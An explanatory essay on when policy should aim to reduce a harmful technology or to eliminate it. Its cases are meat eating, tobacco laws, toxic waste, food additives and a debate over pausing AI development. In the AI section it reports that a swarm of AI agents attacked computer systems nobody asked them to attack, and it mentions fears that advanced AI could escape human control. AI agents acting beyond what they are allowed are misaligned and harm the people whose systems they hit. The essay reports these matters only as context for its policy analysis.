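| Requested cut | Share who agreed | Meat meals saved per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 58% | 2.36 |
| 100% | 26% | 1.96 |

Among 205 Dutch students, the request that worked best was to cut meat by 70%. But these were only intentions, and a week is a short time. Cameron and colleagues also mention a review of earlier studies in which stronger messages, such as "go vegan", seemed to reduce meat eating more. Even if people respond best to a request to halve their meat eating, that doesn't show what they will do later. People who give up meat entirely may persuade their friends to do the same, or they may relapse. One survey suggests that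 84% of new vegetarians do relapse.

### Testing for complacency

Francione's claim that reforms make people comfortable with animal farming can also be tested. In *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022) randomly assigned 1,520 Americans to read an article about companies' promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, the cages themselves, or traffic jams. They then measured opposition to animal farming on a seven-point scale, with questions such as whether people would support banning slaughterhouses.

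Readers of the article about reforms were 0.14 points more opposed to animal farming than readers of the one about traffic, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range was from 0.07 points less opposed to 0.35 points more, which makes a large complacency effect from reading one article very unlikely. The article about cages raised opposition by a statistically significant 0.23 points. Campaigners may therefore do slightly better by describing what is wrong than by announcing progress, although the difference between those two articles could also be due to chance.

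Evidence from what people buy supports the same conclusion. In *Welfare Reforms and Meat Consumption*, Krystal C (2016) reports the economist Jayson Lusk's finding that news coverage of the 2008 campaign for a Californian ban on cages led more people to choose cage-free eggs but didn't change how many eggs people bought overall. Consumers seem to have become neither complacent enough to eat more eggs nor troubled enough to eat fewer. In *Licence to Kill?*, Bryant and Hancox looked for a related effect, in which people who have done one good deed feel free to skip the next. They found no evidence that signing a petition to restrict meat in public canteens made people less willing to pledge a week without meat.

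Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a review updated in 2025, concludes that reforms have either a negligible or a slightly positive effect on attitudes, but accepts that complacency could cancel out the benefits in the long run. Some of its figures partly support Francione's complaint about false reassurance. Companies had made 1,116 promises to go cage-free by the end of 2025. By September of that year, they had reported fulfilling only 16% of them and making no progress on 58%. Shoppers who remember the announcements may think hens are better off than they are.

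A small Belgian survey found more support for the complacency worry. Bruers (2023), in *Animal welfare certified meat is not a stepping stone to meat reduction*, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would like different diets, depending on what everyone else ate. The survey drew on an economic model of harmful customs, in which a halfway option is a stepping stone if people won't go straight from the old custom to the best one, but will go to the halfway option and then move on to the best. If they won't move on, they stay at the halfway option.

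Among 117 meat eaters, eating ordinary meat when everyone else did scored 57 on average and being vegetarian in that situation scored 48, so they would not give up meat on their own. Switching alone to meat with a high-welfare label scored about 63, so they would make that change. But once everyone ate labelled meat, continuing to eat it scored 67 and being vegetarian only about 52. Bruers concluded that society would get stuck on labelled meat, and that campaigners should promote meat substitutes instead.

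However, the survey results don't show that the label would delay elimination. Without it, the same people would have kept eating ordinary meat, which the survey described as involving twice as much suffering. A partial measure delays elimination only if people would otherwise have chosen elimination. This was less clear in a second group, whom Bruers asked about eating "mostly" meat substitutes. In comments on the post, Jeff Kaufman doubted that people can predict how their moral views would change in a different society. Another commenter, who works on campaigns against cages, said that such campaigns mostly remove the worst product from shops rather than add a better one with a reassuring label.

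Substitutes may also reduce the pressure for elimination. Harris (2020), in *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition*, found that people who read about cultured meat and realistic plant-based products became less opposed to animal farming, perhaps because they expected technology to solve the problem. A cheap and tasty substitute could still end a practice without anyone's moral support, so this finding isn't necessarily a reason to avoid substitutes. But promising one years before it is ready could be a mistake.

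The clearest experimental evidence of complacency comes from climate policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein told some participants about a mild measure that would enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. These participants were less likely to support a carbon tax, a much stronger measure, than people who had considered the tax alone. When the researchers explained how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the effect went away, and people still supported the mild measure.

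## Attempting elimination when the attempt may fail

A government can set a tax rate, but it can only attempt elimination, because a ban or treaty may collapse. If a modest measure is almost certain to work, an ambitious one is worth attempting only if its chance of success is high enough. How high depends heavily on what the situation would be if it failed.

### The break-even probability

Let V0 be the value of eliminating the technology, VR the value of a reduction that is sure to succeed, and VF the value of whatever follows a failed attempt at elimination. Doing nothing is worth zero. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value is

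pV0 + (1 − p)VF

The attempt is better than the sure reduction if this exceeds VR. Subtracting VF from both sides gives p(V0 − VF) > VR − VF, and therefore

p > (VR − VF)/(V0 − VF)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose that elimination is worth 100 and the sure reduction 60.

| Value left by a failed attempt | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 0 | 60% |
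| −20 | 67% |

The formula compares the loss from failure with the gain from success. Success gains 40, because it brings 100 instead of 60. If failure leaves 20, it also loses 40, so the attempt needs an even chance of success. If failure leaves 50, it loses only 10, and a one-in-five chance is enough. If failure leaves 60 or more, it loses nothing, and the attempt is always worth making.

The choice also depends on how much the reduction is worth. When each additional unit of the technology does more harm than the last, a deep cut may bring most of the benefit of elimination. If elimination is worth 100, the reduction 95 and a failed attempt 20, the attempt needs about a 94% chance of success to match the reduction.

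A better fallback can raise the value of attempting a ban as much as better odds can, though debates about bans tend to focus on the odds. Suppose elimination is worth 100 and a sure reduction is worth 60. An attempt with a 40% chance of success and a fallback worth 20 has an expected value of 52, which is 8 less than the sure reduction. Raising the chance to 50% would close the gap, and so would raising the fallback to about 33. If p is the chance of success, each extra point on the fallback adds 1 − p to the expected value, so the fallback matters most when success is unlikely. However, opponents who know that a campaign will settle for a comfortable fallback have less reason to give in.

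### What a failed attempt leaves behind

VF is an average over several kinds of failure. Suppose a failed ban has a 50% chance of leaving some useful part in force, worth 40, a 30% chance of leaving nothing, worth 0, and a 20% chance of causing a backlash in which politicians also weaken older rules, worth −40. VF is then 12, and the break-even probability is about 55%.

A failed ban may also drive out the companies that follow safety rules and leave the ones that don't. The harm per use then rises, as it did with bootleg alcohol, and VF can fall below zero.

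Often the most important question is whether the government can still get the reduction after the ban has failed. Suppose it can with probability m and otherwise gets nothing, so that VF is 60m. If the moderate law still has a five in six chance of passing, the fallback is worth 50, and the ban is worth attempting with a one in five chance of success. If the moderate law has only a one in three chance, because the parties have fallen out or the public is tired of the subject, the fallback is worth 20, and the ban needs an even chance of success.

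### Two tobacco laws

New Zealand lost a moderate law in this way. In December 2022, parliament voted 76 to 43 for a law that would have banned tobacco sales to anyone born in 2009 or later, cut the number of shops selling tobacco from 6,000 to 600, and removed 95% of the nicotine from cigarettes. A new coalition took office after the 2023 election and rushed through a repeal in February 2024. According to RNZ's *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government* (2024), the minister in charge, Casey Costello, pointed out that none of the three measures had taken effect, so the repeal wouldn't end anything that had helped reduce smoking. She preferred methods with a record of success, including vapes for adults. The Labour leader, Chris Hipkins, said the repeal would kill people.

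Edwards, Thomson and colleagues (2024), in *Parliamentary voting for smokefree over two decades*, examined how each party voted on ten tobacco and vaping laws. The National Party, which led the new coalition, had supported most of them. It voted against the 2022 law, but its health spokesman, Shane Reti, had backed the law's nicotine limit. Edwards and colleagues think a deal between the parties in 2022 or 2023 might have saved that limit, which modellers expected to produce most of the law's health gains.

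If the full package was worth 100, the nicotine limit alone 80 and repeal zero, Labour needed an 80% chance that the package would survive. But the limit alone wasn't a sure thing either. National governed with two smaller parties, ACT and New Zealand First, that usually voted against tobacco laws, and New Zealand First's manifesto had called for repeal. If the moderate law succeeds with probability q and both laws are worth nothing when they fail, the full package is better when pV0 > qVR, or

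p/q > VR/V0

With these invented values, the package needed to be at least 80% as likely to survive as the limit alone. That requirement is much easier to meet if the limit was also in danger.

The new prime minister, Christopher Luxon, focused his criticism on the generational ban, asking how shops would enforce a rule under which a 36-year-old can buy cigarettes and a 35-year-old can't. PHCC, New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, replied that if all three measures had gone ahead, only about 0.004% of people would have been smoking by 2045, or about seven people aged 35 or 36 in the whole country. This is a good answer to Luxon, but it also implies that by 2045 there would have been almost no smoking left for the generational ban to prevent. Labour had combined the ban, which was easy to ridicule, with a nicotine limit that would, on this modelling, have achieved nearly all of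 the reduction in smoking. The ban would still have been useful if smokers had found ways around the nicotine limit.

New Zealand's failed attempt at a generational smoking ban probably left the country with about as much smoking as it would have had without the law. About 7% of adults smoked daily before the repeal, and that figure barely changed in the year or so after it. But the attempt may have helped elsewhere. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, proposed a very similar ban in 2023, before New Zealand repealed its law.

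Britain's law has neither the nicotine limit nor the cut in the number of shops, so it depends on the one measure that Luxon mocked. But it is better protected in some ways. The Conservatives proposed it and Labour passed it, the kind of agreement that Edwards and colleagues wanted in New Zealand. It also takes nothing away from existing customers, because nobody it covers will be old enough to buy cigarettes legally before it starts on 1 January 2027. ASH's *New year, new smokefree future* explains that the legal age of sale then rises by one year every year.

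When the bill passed, Hazel Cheeseman, who runs the campaign group ASH, called the end of smoking "inevitable", according to 1News' *UK lawmakers back smokefree generation laws earlier repealed in NZ* (2026). That seems too confident. ASH cites a projection that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2% in 2023 to effectively zero by 2050, but about five more parliaments will sit before then. If each has a 10% chance of repealing the law, the law has a 59% chance of lasting until 2050.

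Even so, a late repeal would do much less damage than an early one. The NHS reports that more than four in five smokers start before the age of 20. If Parliament repealed the law in 2047, the first people it covered would be 38, and few of those who had never smoked would be likely to start. Each year the law survives therefore improves the result if elimination eventually fails. New Zealand's law produced no such benefit because an election came before its first measure was due to start.

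### Whether radical demands help moderate ones

A failed demand for elimination might still be useful if it made a smaller demand look reasonable, which social scientists call a radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with two online experiments totaling 2,772 participants. People read about a moderate group campaigning on animal rights or climate change, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. The researchers distinguished radical demands from radical tactics, such as damaging property.

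In experiments, support for a moderate group rose when another group used radical tactics. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with them more. Radical demands did not produce this effect, which weakens the case for demanding elimination in order to win a reduction. However, the experiments measured support for a group, and legislators bargaining over a bill may respond differently to an extreme opening demand.

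A real protest seems to have had a similar effect. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. Here too, people were reacting to disruptive tactics as well as to a demand, so we can't tell from the survey whether the demand alone would have helped.

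### Whether a bad AI pause is likelier than a good one

Some researchers fear that AI systems much more capable than today's could escape human control, with catastrophic results. One proposed response is to halt development of more powerful systems everywhere until people know how to make them safe, which would be elimination, at least for a time. Another is to slow development.

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that even people who care only about catastrophe should oppose a pause. He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop companies from building data centres in the United States. In the formula's terms, he thinks p is small and VF is negative.

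Leicht argues that a majority for a pause would have to combine people worried about catastrophe, the weakest group, with people worried about jobs, energy use and the power of technology companies. Its politicians would want a victory before the next presidential primaries. A domestic moratorium can pass quickly, whereas a treaty that other countries will obey takes years, so he expects the coalition to pass the moratorium and put off the treaty. Computing power, money and talented people would then gather in another country, perhaps one outside democratic control. A single country that refused to join could become the new centre of development. He thinks a failed campaign would also do damage, because moderate politicians could condemn the pause to prove that they were not against technology.

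Supporters of a pause dispute nearly every step of Leicht's argument. They expect concern about AI to keep growing, which would give safety advocates more say over the details than Leicht assumes. They think American security officials would resist a unilateral pause, and that the president would veto it or use it to open negotiations. The bill also includes export controls on chips, which would slow other countries down, though Leicht doubts that such controls would keep working as supply chains moved. Some supporters would welcome even a badly designed slowdown, because they think the race to build superhuman AI probably ends in human extinction whoever wins, so little would be lost by handing another country the lead.

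The hope for a veto seems weak. A movement strong enough to win 60 senators could probably win over the president too, and it is hard to see why officials could turn a moratorium into a treaty but could not block it. The argument about extinction is stronger, but it holds only if the danger is about equally great whoever is in the lead.

Much of this dispute is about values rather than odds. Both sides could agree that a campaign for a pause has a 10% chance of producing a sound treaty, a 20% chance of producing a unilateral moratorium and a 70% chance of producing nothing, and still disagree about whether to support it.

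| Outcome | Value to a critic like Leicht | Value to a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Sound treaty | 100 | 100 |
| Unilateral moratorium | −50 | 10 |
| Nothing passes | −5 | 0 |
| **Expected value of the campaign** | **−3.5** | **12** |
| Moderate rules instead | 40 | 5 |

With these invented values, each side's conclusion follows from its own assumptions. If the chance of a treaty tripled to 30% and the chance of "nothing passes" fell by 20 percentage points to match, the critic's figure would rise only to 17.5, still well below 40. To change the critic's mind, supporters would have to show that a unilateral moratorium does some good or that moderate rules do very little.

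Some opponents also deny that a successful global pause would be worth having. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that enforcing one would require a form of global government powerful enough to risk permanent tyranny. If so, V0 may be lower than VR, in which case no chance of success would be high enough to justify attempting elimination.

Leicht rejects the radical flank argument too. He writes that a radical flank helps moderates who share its aims, and that this campaign had no such moderates. Moderate Democrats had attacked the bill within hours instead of offering a gentler version. There may have been no such moderates at the time, but a gentler version now exists. In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company began calling for slower progress. The executive gave other reasons for doing so, so the evidence doesn't show that the pause campaign contributed.

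### Stored-up computing power

Another objection to a halt is that AI capabilities may jump when it ends. Developers have been using far more computing power for their largest training runs each year. If factories keep making chips while training stops, computing power will build up (a "compute overhang"), and the first developer to start again can use much more of it at once. If capabilities then jump, researchers would have no chance to learn from the systems in between.

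Suppose that without a halt the largest training run would use four times as much computing power each year, and that the halt lasts two years. If the power available to a single run grows by a factor of g each year during the halt, the first run afterwards can be g² times as large as the last one before it. The remaining delay, in years, is

2 × (1 − ln g/ln 4)

| Yearly growth in available power during the halt | Jump when the halt ends | Delay that remains |
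|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 16 times | none |
| 2 times | 4 times | 1 year |
| no growth | none | 2 years |

In this model, a halt never makes powerful AI arrive sooner. In the worst case, it replaces two years of gradual progress with a sudden leap to the same point. That could still be worse than gradual progress if researchers learn mostly by studying each new system, but better if they can use the two years to solve problems with existing systems.

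Critics of the argument doubt that the worst case is likely. Companies that can't sell better models have less reason to buy chips, and governments could let training resume in small steps by capping the size of each run. A ban on building data centres would also prevent much of the computing power from accumulating. Leicht observes that there is little or no overhang today, because developers already use about as much computing power as they can get. He counts this as one of the fortunate conditions that a pause might end, but he also expects a construction ban to crash the AI market, which would leave fewer chips stockpiled. Some supporters of a pause add that any jump after a pause would be small compared with the acceleration they expect once AI systems can do AI research without people. The argument therefore applies mainly to a halt that covers only training, not chip production, and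 ends all at once.

### Slowing or halting

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower progress in AI capabilities but not a halt to training (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that researchers could learn far more from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had changed his mind partly because AI was speeding up its own development, and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

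Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that AI could not be built safely.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that slowing down at home is not enough because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China is determined to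 race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

The two disagree most about VR, the value of slowing down without a treaty. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, so slowing down is worth nearly as much as a successful halt and there is little reason to gamble. Lifland thinks slowing down leaves a great deal of risk, and his plan returns to slow development if talks fail. The harm from failed talks would be the time China gained during them. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six months of fruitless negotiation could use up at least half of it. The short lead also limits what a unilateral halt can achieve, because Chinese developers would pass today's frontier within about a year unless export controls or the loss of American ideas to copy slowed them.

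Others prefer a halt because it is simpler than a speed limit and so easier to enforce, much as Schelling thought "no gas" was an easier rule to keep than "some gas". Supporters of slowing reply that a halt raises the awkward question of when it is safe to start again. But a speed limit requires a similar judgment about whether it is safe to continue.

In his November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than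 a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research, so it can make up most of the lost time. Both descriptions may be right, because the delay sets Anthropic back roughly six weeks against its competitors but gives the world only 2 to 3 more days. The delay also has benefits besides time if the company does improve its security and alignment.

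A measure that sounds smaller could cause a longer delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If the wait were 60 to 90 days, as Amodei suggests for legislation, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. A waiting period has a larger effect than a single delay because it applies to every new model and slows the use of each one to build the next. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a partial measure should target what drives the growth.

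### Reducing now and eliminating later

Governments can sometimes avoid the gamble by reducing use now and attempting elimination later, once they know more. Take the earlier example, in which elimination is worth 100, reduction 60 and failure 20, and the attempt has a 40% chance of success. Suppose the 40% is an average over two equally likely cases. In favourable conditions the attempt succeeds 80% of the time, and in unfavourable conditions it always fails. Nobody yet knows which conditions hold.

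| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Attempt elimination now | 52 |
| Reduce and stop there | 60 |
| Reduce now, and attempt elimination later only if conditions prove favourable | 72 |

In favourable conditions the later attempt is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20, or 84. In unfavourable conditions the government keeps the reduction, worth 60, so the average is 72. The overall chance of elimination is still 40%, so the whole gain comes from not making the attempt when it is bound to fail. If the reduction also stayed in force after a failed attempt, the average would rise to 76. However, harm continues during the wait. If the delay cut the value of elimination from 100 to 90, the staged policy would be worth 68, which is still the best of the three.

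Under the Montreal Protocol, governments began with a 50% cut in CFCs and agreed to assess the controls at least every four years, which gave them regular opportunities to go further as substitutes appeared. Britain's tobacco law instead fixes its later stages in advance. That makes delay harder, because a future government would have to repeal the law rather than just fail to act, but it doesn't allow for what people may learn about illegal sales.

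Leicht proposes a staged plan for AI. Governments would first require transparency, safety reports and protection for whistle-blowers, then build up independent auditing, and finally make targeted rules for the problems auditors found. Critics ask what would happen if the auditors concluded that only a global halt would be safe. The plan doesn't cover that case, so it is a plan for reduction, and governments would have to improvise any attempt at elimination. Lifland's plan starts with a halt and keeps slow development as the fallback. His group, the AI Futures Project, has also considered a more modest start. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic rules may have to come before international ones, although the group's own scenario, *AI 2040*, puts international rules first.

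Staging doesn't work if the first stage is worse than both the starting point and the goal, as with a few vulnerable nuclear weapons, or if it creates an industry powerful enough to block the second stage. It also requires a signal that people can recognise in time to act. Amodei would let governments block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their dangerous capabilities. Lifland supports giving governments that power, but thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over when to use it. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials can measure more easily than danger.

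Timing is the hardest problem. Some opponents of an immediate AI pause think the world may get only one chance to pause and should save it for when the systems are more dangerous. They also fear that if a pause came early and nothing went wrong, the public would turn against all safety measures. *AI pause the case for ASAP* replies that a first pause would make a second more likely, and that nobody can stop development at the exact moment when it becomes necessary. If a halt takes a year to arrange and the warning comes six months before the damage, the halt will come too late. A government in that position has to either attempt elimination before it knows whether elimination is needed or settle for reduction permanently.

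## Why people prefer reaching zero

Some people prefer elimination even when reduction has the higher expected value. Psychologists have found that people often value removing the last part of a risk more than an equally large earlier reduction. If this preference is a mistake, governments that listen to voters will aim for zero too often. But there are also sensible reasons for wanting zero.

### The certainty effect

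In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between imaginary prizes. When the choice was between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of people took the 3,000. When it was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% took the chance of 4,000.

The second choice is the same as the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so someone who maximises expected utility should answer both the same way. Let u be the utility of a prize, with u(0) = 0. The first answer implies that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). The second implies that 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000), which simplifies to u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000) and contradicts the first. Kahneman and Tversky called the extra weight people give to sure outcomes the certainty effect.

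In an example credited to the economist Richard Zeckhauser, someone forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people say they would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to go from four bullets to three, although both purchases lower the probability of death by the same amount, 1/6. Expected-utility reasoning usually gives the opposite answer.

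With four bullets in the gun, three of the six chambers will kill the player even if he pays to remove one bullet, and he has no use for money if he dies. The purchase matters only if the gun stops at one of the other three chambers, one of which holds the bullet he can remove. He is therefore paying to end a one-in-three risk, compared with a one-in-six risk when the gun holds a single bullet.

Suppose that being alive with all his money is worth 1 to him and being dead is worth 0, and let v be the value of being alive after paying the most he would accept to remove one bullet. If the gun has one bullet, v = 5/6. If it has four, (3/6)v = 2/6, so v = 2/3. A lower v means a larger payment, so he should pay more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none. He should pay exactly as much to go from four to three as to remove both bullets from a gun with two.

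This answer depends on money being useless to the dead. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) say in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the usual preference "reverses rationality" if money is worth less to someone who has died. If the player's heirs would benefit from the money as much as he would, the two purchases are worth the same. A parent whose children would be left poor might even be right to pay more to remove the only bullet, because the family would need the money most if the parent died.

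Most people probably don't work this out before answering. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people give small probabilities too much weight and impossible outcomes none, so removing the last bit of risk seems to achieve a lot. In the formula they fitted to later experiments in 1992, removing the only bullet lowers the weight a player gives to death by about 23 percentage points, while going from four bullets to three lowers it by about 11.

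Fear seems to make the effect stronger. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. Cutting the chance of a shock from 99% to 1% therefore seems to be worth about $3, while removing the last 1% is worth $7. The comparison is rough because different people answered for each probability.

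### Two landfills

Zero-risk bias means preferring to remove one risk completely when another option would prevent more harm in total. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, looked for it among people with some influence over American policy on toxic waste. They mailed questionnaires to legislators, judges, economists, environmentalists, experts on hazardous waste, and chief executives of oil and chemical companies. About 18% replied (433 people), ranging from 8.9% of legislators to 44.5% of judges. Those who replied may not be representative of their groups, and staff may have answered for some legislators.

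One question described two cities with leaking landfills and limited money to clean them up. Half the respondents saw a version in which completely cleaning up the smaller city's landfill prevented as many cases of cancer as the alternatives. In the other version, it prevented one fewer case.

| Option | Yearly cancer cases left in the larger city (2 million people) | Cases left in the smaller city (1 million people) | Cases prevented |
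|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Partly clean both landfills | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Completely clean the smaller city's landfill | 6 or 7 | 0 | 6 or 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 |

When all three clean-up plans prevented six cases, 18% of respondents ranked the complete clean-up best. This is hardly evidence of a bias, since a third would have done so by picking at random, and choosing it would not have led to more deaths.

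The other version is more informative. The complete clean-up prevented only five cases, yet 42% of people did not rank it worst, with 11% ranking it best and 31% putting it in the middle. Some of the 31% may have disliked the plan that concentrated on the larger city, because it would leave people in the smaller city with twice the risk of people in the larger one. So 11% is a safer estimate than 42% of how many were drawn to zero itself, though a few of them may have answered carelessly.

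Economists and waste experts showed the pattern least, and legislators, judges and environmentalists showed it most. Baron and colleagues attributed this difference to training in economics and statistics. They thought the bias might help explain why Superfund, the American toxic waste cleanup programme, was spending so much on cleaning some sites completely. But they warned that a mailed questionnaire can't reveal people's reasons, so conclusions about bias "must remain tentative".

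Some respondents wanted zero even where the waste would never hurt anyone. In answer to another question, 17% said a company should clean up a remote site regardless of cost, although the waste there was "completely harmless to people". 40% of environmentalists and 3% of experts said the same. Some respondents may have been thinking of animals, which the question did not mention.

### Safer insecticide

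In *An investigation of the rationality of consumer valuations of multiple health risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) asked more than 1,500 shoppers in North Carolina how much extra they would pay for a safer household product. The products were an insecticide at $10 a bottle and a toilet cleaner at $2. Each caused two types of injury, with 15 injuries of each type per 10,000 bottles. The table gives the average value shoppers placed on each successive cut in both risks.

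| Injuries of each type per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Toilet cleaner, no young children | Toilet cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

In the standard theory, each further cut in risk should be worth slightly less than the one before, partly because the buyer has already spent money on safety. The value of the second cut fits this prediction, but the last cut was worth four to eleven times as much as the second. Between 59% and 75% of shoppers, depending on the product and the household, valued the last cut more than the second.

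Viscusi and colleagues suggest three explanations. Shoppers may overestimate small risks, weight probabilities as Kahneman and Tversky proposed, or want to stop worrying, which the researchers consider quite rational. But if shoppers mainly wanted to stop worrying, they should have offered more to remove the second danger than the first, because only then would the bottle be safe. Insecticide buyers without young children offered $2.05 to remove one danger, $1.85 to remove the other and $3.78 to remove both, slightly less than the sum. Only parents buying insecticide offered noticeably more than the sum to remove both, and that difference could be due to chance.

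Shoppers didn't have to pay these amounts, and their answers to another question suggest that they weren't calculating carefully. When interviewers described a product with 16 injuries of each type instead of 15, between 62% and 77% of shoppers said they wouldn't buy it, however large the discount.

Later research suggests that the preference for zero is real but depends heavily on the setting. In four studies, people chose zero risk more often in abstract tasks than in concrete ones, and someone who chose it in one task was no more likely to choose it in another. Participants thought choosing zero risk was suitable when dividing risks between lottery urns, but not when dividing health risks between people, where they also cared about fairness. The landfill question is about people, so the preference may be weaker in public policy than experiments with gambles suggest.

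### The Delaney Clause

American food law contains a strict preference for zero. The Delaney Clause, which dates from 1958 (DLA Piper, *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause*, 2025), forbids food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or the risk. Congress enacted a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It had estimated that one colouring, Orange No. 17, would give cancer to at most one user in 19 billion, which would probably mean no cases even if everyone in the world used it. In 1987 a federal court rejected the exception, holding that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". Another court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in 1992.

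The rule could increase the total risk from pesticides. The National Research Council warned in *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) that the rule might keep out new pesticides with tiny cancer risks while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. Better instruments also made the rule stricter, because chemists could find residues that nobody could have detected in 1958. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the rule and required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm instead.

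The clause still applies to colourings, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of Red Dye No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines. The FDA reported in the Federal Register (2025) that large doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats, apparently through a hormonal process to which rats are much more sensitive than people. Tests on female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs had found no cancer. The FDA put the highest human intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the dose with no relevant effect in rats at 35.8. It called this a 210-fold margin, although those two figures give about 143. It concluded that the dye met the general standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm, but the clause still required a ban.

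The ban takes effect in January 2027 for food and a year later for medicines. It will probably prevent very little cancer, if any. The FDA stopped allowing the dye in cosmetics in 1990 because of the same tumours. The rule allowed no exceptions for food either, but the FDA didn't enforce it there until after campaigners filed a petition in 2022.

The FDA still uses the Delaney Clause. In November 2026 it revoked approval for certain uses of three solvents in colourings, citing the clause and the fact that industry had abandoned some uses, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026). Banning something that companies no longer use costs almost nothing. Consumer groups nevertheless complained that technicalities could still let carcinogens into food, according to Zimmerman's *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals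 used in food dye production* (2026).

The Delaney Clause, which may look like zero-risk bias written into law, is easier to defend for colourings than for pesticides. A colouring makes food look nicer, and manufacturers can usually find another one, so society loses little if a banned one turns out to be harmless. Farmers may have no good replacement for a pesticide. A rigid rule also prevents manufacturers from talking officials into exceptions, which mattered in 1958, when scientists had little idea how to estimate the risk from a tiny dose.

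Patt and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment*, complain that regulators prefer standards such as one part per million to three or seven, even when the choice has little to do with how much protection people get. Zero has the same appeal, but choosing a conspicuous limit isn't always a mistake, because it can also be easier to keep to, as Schelling argued about poison gas.

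### When preferring zero is reasonable

The landfill question rules out some good reasons for preferring zero, but not all of them. It gives the number of cancer cases, so respondents can't justify the complete clean-up by saying that the last units of pollution do the most damage. But it leaves out what happens after the clean-up. A partly cleaned landfill may need monitoring for decades, and a respondent who assumed this could have preferred the complete clean-up so that the money saved on monitoring could be spent on preventing cancer elsewhere.

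People may also choose the complete clean-up for relief from worry, which the question doesn't rule out. The complete clean-up leads to one more case of cancer a year than the alternatives, but it also frees a million people from living near a leaking landfill. If preventing a case is worth $10 million, relief worth $10 a year to each of them would make up for the extra case. Zeckhauser and Sunstein count reassurance as a real benefit, and give the example of mounted police, who may catch fewer criminals than officers in cars but do more to calm the public.

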